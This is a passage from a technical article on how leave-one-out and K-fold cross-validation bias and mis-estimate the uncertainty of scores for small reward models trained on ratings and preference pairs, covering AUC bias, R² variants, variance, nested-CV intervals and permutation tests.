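If every training set has the same share of good outputs, that share can't leak information about the held-out outputs. Stratification achieves this by giving each fold the same mix of labels, but it works only when the labels divide evenly among the folds. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, folds of five observations gave an average AUC of 0.50 when the share of positive labels was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. When the share was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, a fold of five couldn't match it, and every average was below 0.45. Parker and colleagues point out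 that ten folds of three can't be stratified when two labels are equally common, which would be the case with 15 good replies and 15 bad ones.

Austin and colleagues propose rebalanced leave-one-out for cases like this. For each held-out observation, the analyst also removes a randomly chosen training observation with the opposite label, so all training sets have the same mix of labels. With this method, both the dummy predictor and logistic regression averaged an AUC of about 0.5 on random data.

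This method removes one more training observation per fold, which Austin and colleagues consider negligible. That is reasonable for a dataset of 250, but less so when one label is rare. With five good outputs among 20, every training set would contain only four good ones, whichever output the analyst holds out. Because the extra observation is chosen at random, repeating the procedure can also give a different score, which ordinary leave-one-out avoids.

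For ratings, removing one observation may not restore the mean exactly. The regression version removes the observation whose removal brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it, or removes nothing if no removal would help. In simulations with random data, the median R² of ridge regression rose from −0.016 to −0.009, so the correction was only partial.

Austin and colleagues also tested the method on 49 datasets from the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository, each cut to 50 observations. The median AUC of logistic regression was 0.74 with leave-one-out and 0.81 with the rebalanced version. On some datasets the leave-one-out AUC was 0, while no rebalanced AUC was below 0.4. With only two summary features as input, the lower quartile of AUC was 0.06 with leave-one-out and 0.54 with rebalancing. Where prediction was nearly perfect, the two methods agreed.

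Scores in four published medical analyses changed much less. The largest increase was from 0.796 to 0.817, for a model that detects chronic fatigue syndrome from blood tests, and the smallest was from 0.692 to 0.697, for a model that predicts preterm birth. The data for these models had a clear signal. A small preference dataset with a weak signal is more like the harder benchmark datasets.

Another solution is to compare only predictions made by the same model. Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one good and one bad output together, fits the model to the rest, and checks whether the good one gets the higher score. Repeating this for every good–bad pair gives an AUC. With 50 good and 50 bad outputs, this takes 2,500 fits, compared with 100 for leave-one-out, but the extra computation hardly matters for a small regression. With larger folds, the analyst can compute an AUC in each fold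 and average the results, as Parker and colleagues recommend.

Austin and colleagues advise against the shortcut of standardising each held-out prediction against the same model's predictions on its training set. On random data, this worked for logistic regression, but for a model that copies the label of the nearest observation it pushed the AUC above 0.5, and above 0.8 when one label was rare. Such a model predicts only 0 or 1, so many predictions are tied, and standardising breaks those ties using the leaked mean.

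### Why it favours weak regularization

The bias matters even to developers who don't plan to report an AUC, because they also use cross-validation to choose settings such as the penalty in ridge regression. A stronger penalty brings predictions closer to the training mean, where distributional bias is most harmful.

On random data, no penalty is better than another, but Austin and colleagues found that leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0 for the strongest penalties and an average of 0.48 for the weakest. An analyst choosing by AUC would therefore pick a weak penalty. In real data on side effects of a cancer treatment, the penalties that scored best under leave-one-out were at least 10,000 times weaker than those that scored best under the rebalanced version. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the penalty by a separate cross-validation inside each training set, didn't remove the problem when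 the outer loop was still ordinary leave-one-out.

Geroldinger and colleagues describe a case where the bias would change the choice of method. They predicted diabetes from waist–hip ratio and sex in 198 people, 29 of whom had it. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.468 for ridge regression and 0.54 for two other forms of logistic regression, so ridge looked worse than guessing. Every other resampling method they tried gave the three models similar scores. In their simulations, which used samples of 50 and 100, the leave-one-out AUC of ridge regression was too low by an average of 0.274 in its worst scenario, where the bias for the other two models was only about a quarter as large.

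This bias is a problem in small samples, where models often need shrunken weights to predict at all. In Tipton's smartphone example, ridge regression turned a negative leave-one-out R² into a positive one. Tuning the penalty by pooled correlation or AUC could steer someone away from ridge regression. It is safer to choose the penalty by squared error for ratings or log loss for labels.

### The reference mean and the size of the folds

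Averaging AUC over folds removes the bias, but averaging R² over small folds can create a much bigger one, because some software compares the model with the mean of the held-out fold. That mean is calculated from the same ratings used to test the model.

Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, traced a result in *Putting Psychology to the Test* (2021) to this choice. The 2021 paper used data from 15 laboratories that had repeated the same experiment. Participants imagined having a ticket, either free or paid for, to a football game on a freezing day, and rated on a nine-point scale how likely they were to go. The model predicted the rating from a single feature, whether the ticket was free. All 15 laboratories had found a statistically significant effect. The median training R² was 0.051, but the median with 10-fold cross-validation was −0.128, which the 2021 paper attributed to overfitting.

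Simmons doubted that a regression with one yes-or-no feature could overfit so badly. The worst score, −0.881, came from 113 participants at Koç University in Istanbul, mostly because of one fold with an R² of −8.077. By chance, all 11 ratings in that fold were between 7 and 9, with a mean of 8.73, while the training mean was 6.91. The fitted model was almost the same as in a fold with an R² of 0.019. It could not have predicted such high ratings from the training data.

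A short calculation shows how harsh this version of R² is. If the ratings are normally distributed, a model that predicts the mean of m training ratings has an expected R² on a fold of t ratings of

−(1 + t/m)/(t − 3), for t greater than 3.

With 113 ratings, that is about −0.14 for ten folds and −0.04 for three. The score improves with fewer folds even though each model trains on less data. Simmons saw the same pattern in the real data, where switching from ten folds to three raised the R² for Koç University from −0.881 to 0.027.

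Pooling the predictions and computing a single R² avoids most of this penalty. Simmons reports that pooling raised the median for the 15 laboratories from −0.128 to −0.031, and the lowest score from −0.881 to −0.151. The models still predict poorly, with a median slightly below zero, but the scores are no longer evidence of severe overfitting. The prediction errors are also too similar for severe overfitting, since the average absolute error on the nine-point scale was at most 0.06 points larger on held-out ratings than on training ratings.

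In 13 of the 15 laboratories, Simmons found a slightly smaller root mean squared error on held-out data than on training data. With least squares, pooling the squared errors over equal folds can't give this result, so it probably comes from taking the square root within each fold before averaging.

Software packages differ in how they calculate cross-validated R² by default, enough to change the conclusion. According to Simmons, the Python package scikit-learn averages the R² of the folds, with each fold's own mean as the reference. The R package caret instead squares the correlation within each fold, so its R² is never negative, even for a model that ranks everything backwards. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* uses another version, which pools the predictions and uses the mean of all observed values as the reference. A published cross-validated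 R² is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used.

### Which measures are immune

Lei's result on expected error implies that an average over single observations is safe if the observations are independent draws. Such averages include squared error, absolute error and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score were nearly unbiased in the same simulations that gave such low AUCs.

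Accuracy on good and bad labels belongs to this group too, except when the analyst fixes the balance of labels in advance, which biases the score. Suppose an analyst collects exactly 15 good replies and 15 bad ones, and the model predicts whichever label is more common in its training set. Leaving out a good reply leaves 14 good and 15 bad, so the model predicts "bad", and leaving out a bad reply makes it predict "good". All 30 predictions are wrong. If the labels were instead 30 independent coin tosses, an exact tie would occur in only 14% of samples, and higher scores in the other samples would bring the average back to exactly 50%.

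The table gives the scores of the model that predicts only the training mean, or the more common label, on 30 observations from a null dataset.

| Measure | How the analyst computes it | Score | Score without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | leave-one-out | 1.03σ² on average | 1.03σ² |
| R² | leave-one-out, training means as reference | 0 | 0 |
| R² | leave-one-out, mean of all ratings as reference | −0.07 | 0 |
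| R² | average of five folds, each fold's mean as reference | −0.42 on average | 0 |
| Correlation | pooled, leave-one-out | −1 | none, as one model's predictions are all equal |
| AUC | pooled, leave-one-out | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUC | leave-pair-out | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | leave-one-out, labels drawn at random | 50% on average | 50% |
| Accuracy | leave-one-out, exactly 15 good and 15 bad | 0% | 50% |

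The fourth row assumes normally distributed ratings. A reward model with real features will usually have less extreme scores than these, but stronger regularization brings its scores closer to them.

### Do preference pairs have this problem?

A Bradley–Terry model without an intercept can't leak the mean label, because its training loss depends on each pair only through d, the preferred reply's features minus the rejected one's. Swapping the two replies in the data file reverses both the sign of the feature difference and the recorded choice, so d, the fitted weights and the held-out accuracy stay the same. Whether the first reply won in 8 or 12 of 20 pairs therefore depends only on the arbitrary order of replies in the file, and the model can't use it. With no features, the model predicts a tie for every pair.

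Pairwise accuracy is also fair on average. When preferences are coin tosses, the held-out preference is unrelated to the pairs used for training, so the expected accuracy is exactly 50% whatever weights the model has learned, with ties counting as half correct. This holds for any number of pairs and any features.

A particular dataset can still score far below 50%, because leaving out a pair shifts the weights even when there is no mean to shift. Example B is an extreme case. If the person preferred the reply with the worked example in exactly 10 of the 20 pairs, leaving out one of those 10 leaves a majority of 10 to 9 against worked examples, and the model gets the held-out pair wrong. Leaving out one of the other 10 leaves a majority of 10 to 9 in favor, and the model gets that pair wrong too, so the leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. With random preferences, this occurs in 17.6% of samples.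 In all the others, the accuracy equals the majority's share of the pairs, which is at least 55%. An accuracy of 0% in example B therefore means only that the sample was evenly split, not that the model has learned the person's taste backwards.

Pooled measures lack this protection. Suppose the analyst of example B scores all 40 replies with the leave-one-out models and computes one AUC for preferred against rejected replies. The weight is larger when the held-out pair comes from the minority than when it comes from the majority, so replies in pairs the model ranks wrongly get larger scores than replies in pairs it ranks correctly. With random preferences, this AUC averages about 0.43.

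An intercept brings back the mean label. There can be a good reason to include one, since raters may favour whichever reply they see first. The model is then

P(first reply preferred) = σ(b + w · (x(first) − x(second))),

and b depends on how often the first reply won in the training set. Swapping a pair now changes the fit. If the first reply won in exactly half of the pairs, a model with only the intercept has a leave-one-out accuracy of 0%, just like the model for 15 good and 15 bad replies.

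An analyst can create this situation by accident. Preference datasets often list the preferred reply first, but standard logistic regression software needs examples of both outcomes. One fix is to flip every second pair, which makes the labels exactly balanced. If the software adds an intercept, as many packages do by default, accuracy on a null dataset will tend to be below 50%. Turning the intercept off solves this. Alternatively, the analyst can enter each pair in both orders and hold out the two copies together. Half of the training labels are then 1 in every fold, and by symmetry the intercept is zero.

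Ratings can cause the same problem even when the final measure compares pairs. Suppose an analyst predicts each of the 30 ratings in example A by leave-one-out, then estimates pairwise accuracy by counting how often the higher-rated of two replies has the higher prediction. The two predictions come from different regressions. For the model that predicts only the mean, the higher-rated reply always gets the lower prediction, so the score is 0%. To avoid this, the analyst has to hold out both replies together and score them with the same regression. Thirty replies form 435 pairs, and a linear regression with five features is quick enough to fit 435 times.

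## How much cross-validated scores vary

Leave-one-out has very little bias as an estimate of squared error, and for most models its variance is not high either. Example B is one exception. Many courses and textbooks nevertheless teach that the variance is high, and Baygin and colleagues make a cautious version of this claim in their overview table, on the grounds that leave-one-out predictions are strongly coupled. If the teaching were right, an analyst with 30 ratings might do better with 5-fold or 10-fold, despite their smaller training sets.

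### The argument from overlapping training sets

The variance of an average of n held-out losses is

(variance of one loss)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance between two losses).

The second term would be zero if the losses were independent, but in cross-validation it usually isn't, because the models share training data. In example A, any two leave-one-out training sets share 28 of their 29 ratings, and any two 5-fold training sets share 18 of 24. According to the argument, more overlap makes the models more alike, which makes their errors more correlated and the average more variable.

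The argument is incomplete for two reasons. In 5-fold cross-validation, one model predicts all six ratings in a fold, so those predictions come from the same training set. Each shared training rating also has less influence on a model trained on 29 ratings than on one trained on 24. O'Connell and Speiser show that the covariance due to shared training data is roughly proportional to the number of shared observations divided by the square of the training set's size. With 30 ratings, the average overlap between training sets in 5-fold is 19.2 (counting each rating paired with itself), and 19.2/24² is 1/30. In leave-one-out it is 28.03, and 28.03/29² is also 1/30. With n ratings, this ratio is 1/n for any number of folds.

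Two losses can also be correlated because each observation helps train the model that predicts the other. Again, the total is about the same for any number of folds.

### Testing and training influence

O'Connell and Speiser begin with the two ways each observation affects the score. It contributes its own loss when held out, and it changes the losses of other observations by helping to train the models that predict them. For example, a rating of 1 from someone who nearly always gives 7 or 8 will have a large loss when held out, and will worsen the regression's predictions when it is in the training set.

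For K-fold cross-validation, the variance of the score is approximately

(V + T + 2C)/n.

Here V is the variance of the observations' influence through testing, T is the variance of their influence through training, and C is the covariance between the two influences. The number of folds doesn't appear in the formula. The full version adds terms for the joint effects of two or more observations and is exact at any sample size. It requires independent observations, training sets of equal size, a fitting method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the data, and a score that is an average over single observations.

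The training terms T and C vanish in large samples when training minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, as with least squares scored by squared error or a Bradley–Terry model scored by log loss. They may not vanish when a Bradley–Terry model is scored by pairwise accuracy, because training doesn't minimise that quantity. In a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser, the training terms made up 45% of the approximate variance of a Brier score.

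K-fold is also better than repeated random splits because it tests every observation equally often. Ten random splits into 90% training and 10% test data take as many fits as 10-fold, but they test some observations several times and others never. If the training terms are negligible, this uneven testing raises the variance by about 90%. The increase is inversely proportional to the number of splits, so with 100 random splits it would be about 9%.

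### Sampling variance and split noise

The variance of a score has two sources. Sampling variance comes from which observations happened to be in the dataset, and split noise comes from how they were divided into folds. Leave-one-out has only one possible split, so it has no split noise.

We can calculate both parts exactly for the model that predicts the mean of its training ratings, scored by squared error on 30 normally distributed ratings. The table gives standard deviations in units of σ², the variance of the ratings.

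| Folds | From sampling | From splitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.139 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.274 | 0.049 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 0.028 | 0.274 |
| 30 (leave-one-out) | 0.272 | 0 | 0.272 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the two squares. Leave-one-out has the smallest total, but 5-fold is only 2% above it. For a stable model like this one, nearly all the variation comes from the sample, and no choice of folds can remove it.

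O'Connell and Speiser prove more generally that if sampling variance doesn't increase with training set size, no K-fold scheme has a smaller variance than leave-one-out, apart from terms that become negligible in large samples. Burn also notes that, contrary to the usual claim, leave-one-out may have no more variance than K-fold.

The result requires the joint effects of several observations to be small compared with their separate effects. The observations must also be independent, which several pairs from the same person or prompt may not be. Finally, each fit must depend only on its own training set. Setting a ridge penalty in proportion to the full sample size breaks this last condition, because the same penalty then shrinks the weights more in smaller training sets. In simulations by O'Connell and Speiser, measured variances were between 0.99 and 1.06 times the predicted ones, but the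 simulations used 250 to 1,000 observations and a smooth model.

AUC is an exception. When the analyst computes it within each fold, K-fold compares only the good and bad outputs that share a fold, which is about 1/K of all combinations. More folds mean larger training sets but fewer comparisons, so an intermediate number of folds can be best. In the same simulations, 5-fold had a lower variance than 10-fold at every sample size. Leave-pair-out avoids the problem because it compares every good output with every bad one. Pairwise accuracy isn't affected, since K-fold tests every preference pair.

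### Models that change abruptly

Sampling variance can increase with the size of the training set when a model is unstable. Baygin and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 80 observations, two equally common labels and 20 features, five of which were informative. On each dataset, they cross-validated linear discriminant analysis, which separates the labels with a weighted sum of the features, and an unpruned decision tree, which can change its structure when a single observation is missing.

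| Model | Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | leave-one-out | 75.5% | 5.5 points |
| Linear discriminant | 10-fold | 75.3% | 6.0 points |
| Decision tree | leave-one-out | 66.4% | 8.8 points |
| Decision tree | 10-fold | 66.0% | 7.5 points |

Leave-one-out varied less for the linear model and more for the tree. Neither gap is large, given that a standard deviation estimated from 100 datasets has a standard error of about 7%. Testing a fixed model on 80 new observations would give a standard deviation of about 5 points at either model's accuracy. The difference between the models is clearer, since the linear model was close to that minimum and the tree was far above it.

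Example B shows how leave-one-out can have the higher variance. With a 60% preference for worked examples, the leave-one-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 21.8 points around its mean of 56.3%. Most of this variation comes from the 11.7% of samples that split evenly and so score 0%. Among the other samples, the standard deviation is only 7.8 points.

In 10-fold cross-validation, each fold holds two pairs. In an evenly split sample, some folds contain one choice for worked examples and one against. Removing such a fold leaves a nine-to-nine tie, which counts as half right, so an evenly split sample scores 26% on average instead of 0%. Over all samples, 10-fold has a mean of 56.0% and a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Removing the noise from how pairs are assigned to folds would reduce the standard deviation only to 16.3 points, so the sampling variance is larger with 19 training pairs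 than with 18, partly because 19 pairs can't tie.

The Bradley–Terry model in example B is simple, but a single pair can reverse the sign of its weight when the sample is nearly balanced. This becomes rare with more data. With 200 pairs and the same 60% preference, only about 0.1% of samples tie, and the leave-one-out standard deviation falls to about 4 points. The warning about leave-one-out therefore applies most to small datasets with weak signals. Scoring by log loss would avoid abrupt changes in the score, because moving the weight slightly past zero barely changes the predicted probabilities.

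### What repeating K-fold can reduce

Analysts often repeat K-fold with new random folds and average the results. With R repeats, the variance is exactly

sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R.

For the model that predicts the mean, repeating 5-fold cross-validation endlessly would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.278σ² to 0.274σ², which is still slightly higher than for a single leave-one-out run. O'Connell and Speiser show that, under one further condition on how observations interact, it is better to use a fixed number of fits on one run with many folds than on repeated runs with fewer. With 30 ratings and 30 fits, that would mean running leave-one-out once rather than 10-fold three times. Repetition is more useful when the score depends heavily on the random split, as with few folds, unstable models or an AUC computed within folds.

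The spread of scores across repeats measures only the variation from how the data are split. For the mean-only model, the standard deviation of repeated 5-fold scores would be about 0.05σ² on a typical dataset, compared with 0.28σ² for scores from fresh datasets. Reporting the first figure as the uncertainty would understate it by a factor of more than five.

Baygin and colleagues give a hypothetical classification example with 120 observations, in which 20 repeats of 5-fold cross-validation have a mean accuracy of 88.3% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points. They rightly describe the 1.2 points as a summary of the repeats, not a confidence interval. Even for a fixed model with 88.3% accuracy, measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points across test sets of 120 observations.

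### Why the usual standard error is too small

The usual standard error of a cross-validated score is the standard deviation of the n held-out losses divided by √n. This formula treats the losses as independent, so it leaves out the covariances between them. These are typically positive, so the standard error is typically too small.

In example A, with normal noise and even leverage, the leave-one-out error has a standard deviation of 0.36σ², and the usual standard error is slightly too small at about 0.32σ². The shortfall is much larger in example B. If a sample has 12 choices for worked examples and 8 against, the leave-one-out accuracy is 60% and the usual standard error is 11 points, about half the true value of 21.8. If the sample is evenly split, the accuracy is 0% and the usual standard error is zero, because all 20 losses are the same.

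Bates and colleagues simulated a harder problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. They fitted logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, then built 90% confidence intervals from the usual standard error. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. Even with ordinary least squares and ten observations per feature, the miss rate was about 50% higher than intended.

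### No unbiased estimate for every distribution

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that estimating the missing covariances from the held-out losses cannot give a variance estimate that is unbiased for all distributions.

The proof is short. Let μ be the expected loss, v the variance of a single loss, w the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and u the covariance of two losses in different folds. With t observations per fold, the variance of the score is

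[v + (t − 1)w + (n − t)u]/n.

Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased estimator could use only squares of losses and products of two losses. Let a, b and c be the total weights that such an estimator gives to squares, to products within a fold and to products across folds. Its expected value is then

a(v + μ²) + b(w + μ²) + c(u + μ²).

For this to equal the variance for all v, w and u, a must be 1/n, b must be (t − 1)/n and c must be (n − t)/n. These weights add up to 1. But the variance doesn't contain μ², so they must also add up to 0, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for leave-one-out (t = 1), where there are no products within a fold but the other two weights still add up to 1.

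If all the held-out losses from one dataset are high, the method may have a high expected loss, or its expected loss may be low and this sample may have raised all the losses together. One dataset isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and repeating K-fold on it doesn't help because the repeats aren't independent.

The missing covariances can be large. In least-squares simulations with 30 features, Bengio and Grandvalet found that covariance between folds contributed much of the variance in small samples. When they added outliers, its contribution was comparable to that of the variance of individual losses, even with 20 observations per weight.

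The theorem rules out a formula that works for every distribution, but a formula can exist under specific assumptions about the distribution. For the model that predicts the mean of normally distributed ratings, the variance of the leave-one-out error is 2n²σ⁴/(n − 1)³. The only unknown is σ⁴, and s⁴(n − 1)/(n + 1) is an unbiased estimate of it, where s² is the sample variance. *Unbiased estimator for the variance of the leave-one-out cross-validation estimator* (Sivula, Magnusson and Vehtari, 2020) presents an estimator for another special case, a Bayesian normal model with fixed variance. Neither formula would be reliable for ratings clustered at one end of a short scale.

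### Intervals from nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues get around the theorem by doing more than a single round of cross-validation. They call their method nested cross-validation, but unlike the nested cross-validation used to choose a penalty, it measures uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate on the other K − 1 folds to get an estimated error.
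3. Fit a model to those K − 1 folds and measure its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two results.
5. Subtract the part of that squared difference that comes from the small size of the fold, estimated as the variance of its losses divided by their number.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average.

The fold set aside serves as new data, so the procedure directly measures how far a cross-validated error typically is from the true error of the fitted model. The average estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation on a slightly smaller sample, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by (K − 1)/K to adjust for the difference in size. They use the square root of the result in place of the usual standard error and also correct the interval for bias.

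The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the fitted model's true error in their experiments, which all used 10-fold cross-validation. A correct method would miss 10% of the time.

| Data | Observations | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, logistic regression, 20 features | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
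| Simulated, penalised linear regression, 500 features | 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Simulated, penalised linear regression, 500 features | 100 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates of US communities, 99 features | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Radar images of crops, 174 features | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

The nested intervals are much closer to the intended rate, though they don't always match it. They require about 1,000 times as many model fits, which took around ten seconds for the logistic regression with 1,000 features. That is practical for a small reward model, but not when each fit means fine-tuning a large neural network.

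The variance in step 5 is harder to estimate when the sample is very small. With 30 ratings and ten folds, each held-out fold contains three ratings, so step 5 estimates a variance from only three losses. The outer folds can't be single observations, because a variance can't be estimated from one loss. An analyst could use five folds of six ratings, though this makes the training sets smaller.

O'Connell and Speiser also mention simulating new datasets from an estimated population and repeating the whole cross-validation on each. In example A, this would mean fitting the regression, drawing new features and ratings from the fitted model, and recording how much the leave-one-out error varies. The simulation includes every source of variance, but its accuracy depends on the estimated population, and 30 ratings don't give a precise estimate.

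### Comparing two reward models

A developer choosing between two sets of features needs to know the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. If both models are tested on the same folds, a sample that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that comparing two models is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either. But Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem still applies, so there is no universal unbiased estimate of the variance of the difference. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and Vehtari, 2020) addresses the same problem for Bayesian models.

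A common mistake is to treat the differences from all folds and repeats as independent. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 paired differences from 10-fold splits, with a mean of 2.5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 4. An ordinary t-test divides the variance by 50 and gives p = 0.00006. Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 correction replaces 1/50 with 1/50 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test to training observations, and gives p = 0.09.

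Under the ordinary test, more repeats make almost any difference significant, because 1/50 falls to 1/500 without any new data. Adding 1/9 prevents this. The correction is approximate. O'Connell and Speiser show that for random splits it can be too large or too small unless the model minimises the reported loss.

### How wide the error bars are in practice

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracies with accuracies on large sets of new data. In brain-imaging studies, the cross-validated figure was at least 10 percentage points too high in about 5% of cases and at least 10 points too low in another 5%. Simulations with 100 observations and a true accuracy of 75% gave similar errors. Neither leave-one-out nor 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the data gave precise estimates, and leave-one-out had slightly wider error bars.

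Most of this variation is unavoidable. Even if training added none, a model with a true accuracy of 75%, scored on 100 independent predictions, would land within about 7 points of its true accuracy 90% of the time. The table gives the corresponding range for preference pairs and a true accuracy of 60%.

| Preference pairs | Range containing about 90% of scores |
|---|---|
| 20 | 60% ± 18 points |
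| 50 | 60% ± 11 points |
| 100 | 60% ± 8 points |
| 200 | 60% ± 6 points |
| 400 | 60% ± 4 points |

Getting a cross-validated score within 5 points of the true value takes about 260 preference pairs, even before counting the variation from training. The standard error across folds makes scores look more precise than they are. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated from it were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

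When scores are this noisy, an analyst who tries many models can also find a good result by chance. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He cross-validated almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. Someone who tries many feature sets and penalties on 30 preference pairs and reports only the best score runs the same risk.

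## Telling a weak signal from no signal

With 20 pairs, a leave-one-out accuracy of 60% in example B is slightly more common when the person chooses by coin toss than when they have a real 60:40 preference for worked examples. This is easy to miss because 60% is exactly the accuracy that a 60:40 preference would suggest.

### The exact distribution for example B

In example B, a 10–10 split scores 0% and any other split scores the majority's share, so the binomial distribution gives how often each score occurs.

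| Leave-one-out accuracy | Random preferences | Real 60:40 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 55% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| 60% | 24.0% | 21.5% |
| 65% | 14.8% | 18.0% |
| 70% | 7.4% | 12.9% |
| 75% or more | 4.1% | 12.7% |

With random preferences, the mean cross-validation score is exactly 50%, but no individual dataset scores 50%. The median is 60%, and the standard deviation is 24 percentage points, compared with 11 for a fixed model tested on 20 new pairs.

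The binomial test is wrong here because it treats the 20 held-out predictions as independent coin tosses. For 15 correct predictions, the one-sided test gives p = 0.021. But the model learns from the sample whether to favor worked examples, so it gets at least 15 right whenever at least 15 choices go the same way, for or against them. The probability of that happening by chance is 0.041, twice the test's figure. The same doubling applies to every score above 50%.

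At a 5% threshold, the error happens to do no harm with 20 pairs, because the next lower score, 70%, already has a binomial p-value of 0.058. It does do harm with 100 pairs, where an accuracy of 59% has a binomial p-value of 0.044 but random preferences produce a score at least that high in 8.9% of datasets. The binomial test is correct when the test pairs are independent and were collected after the model was fixed.

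### Counting positive scores

A developer of personalised reward models might fit the model of example B separately to each of 20 people and count how many of the 20 accuracies are above 50%. If all 20 people choose at random, each accuracy still has an 82.4% chance of being above 50%. A two-sided sign test, which treats "above" and "below" as equally likely, would then be significant at the 5% level about 87% of the time. Averaging the 20 accuracies avoids this problem, because their expected value is 50%.

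Using margins instead of accuracy reverses the problem. The margin of a held-out pair is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. Let d be +1 for each choice in favour of the worked example and −1 for each choice against, and let the weight for a held-out pair be the mean of the other d's. The sum of the n held-out margins is then

(S² − n)/(n − 1), where S is the sum of all the d's.

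On a null dataset S² is n on average, so the sum has a mean of zero. The sum is negative whenever S is within one standard deviation, √n, of zero, which happens in about 68% of large null samples and 74% of samples of 20. With 20 pairs, the sum cannot fall below −1.05 but can reach 20, so a few large positive values balance many small negative ones. A developer who counted positive sums would find that fewer than half are positive and conclude that the models do worse than chance.

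A reader's comment under Poldrack's post describes the first of these two cases. The reader used a matched filter, whose weights are the difference between the average features of two classes. The reader scaled these weights to a fixed length before applying them to the held-out observation. On random data the mean score was zero, but the distribution had a long left tail and a median above zero, so sign tests and signed-rank tests gave highly significant results. With a single feature, scaling the weight to a fixed length leaves only its sign, which makes the score equivalent to accuracy in example B. Without the scaling, the long tail is on the right.

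Both problems shrink as features are added. The reader found the skew pronounced with fewer than about ten dimensions and negligible with 20 to 100. For raw margins with independent features of equal variance, the share of large null samples with a negative sum falls from 68% with one feature to 58% with five and 54% with 20. Small reward models are therefore the most exposed to the skew. The reader advised comparing means across people and using a resampling test for a single person.

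### Permutation tests

A permutation test is one such resampling test. It replaces the binomial distribution with the scores that the same analysis produces when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the complete analysis on the real data and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels. For ratings, reassign them to the replies at random. For preference pairs, toss a coin for each pair to decide which reply counts as preferred.
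3. Run the complete analysis again on the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how many scores are at least as high as the real one, include the real one in the count, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

Golland and Fischl applied permutation tests to classifiers of medical scans in 2003. In example B, going through all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible outcomes of the coin tosses gives the exact probabilities in the table. The permutation p-value is 0.041 for a score of 75% and 0.115 for a score of 70%.

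A permutation test is valid even for scores with distributional bias. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) points out that the bias cancels because every shuffled dataset has the same bias. The paper also reports that Schreiber and Krekelberg recommended permutation tests over binomial tests and t-tests because results from different folds are correlated.

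The bias cancels only if the analyst repeats the whole analysis on each shuffle, including any step that looks at the labels, such as choosing features or a penalty. An analyst who chooses the five best features on the real labels and then shuffles only for the final regression is comparing a model whose features were chosen to fit its labels with models whose features were not. The analyst also has to redraw stratified folds after each shuffle, since the new labels no longer divide evenly among the old folds. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention an alternative that takes less computation, which is to leave the labels in their folds and shuffle the features.

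Computation is rarely an obstacle for small models. In linear regression, an observation's leave-one-out error equals its training residual divided by one minus its leverage, so each shuffle of example A requires fitting one regression instead of 30. The number of shuffles limits the precision of the p-value. With a true p-value of 0.05, the standard error is 0.013 for 300 shuffles, 0.007 for 1,000 and 0.002 for 10,000.

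The main assumption of a permutation test is that, without a signal, every shuffled version of the data would have been as likely as the real one. Independent judgements satisfy this, but several judgements of the same prompt, or from the same person, may not. If someone disliked all four replies to one prompt, shuffling the ratings one by one would scatter those low ratings across prompts. The shuffled datasets would then be less clustered than real data without a signal, and the p-value would usually be too small. When judgements are grouped like this, the analyst has to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups.

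Using coin tosses also assumes that a rater with no preference between the features would choose either reply equally often. This assumption can fail if raters favour whichever reply they see first and the replies with worked examples usually came first. Randomising the display order prevents this. If the data has already been collected, the analyst can include an intercept and shuffle the record of which position won across the pairs, which keeps the number of first-position wins fixed.

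A small p-value is evidence that the features are related to the judgements, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions are good enough to use. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) adds a second test, which checks whether a classifier uses combinations of features, such as hedging that bothers a reader only in short replies. The test shuffles each feature separately within each class, which preserves the feature's relation to the label but breaks the links between features. If the classifier does no better on the real data than on the shuffled data, there is no evidence that it uses such combinations.

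### Why held-out tests miss real effects

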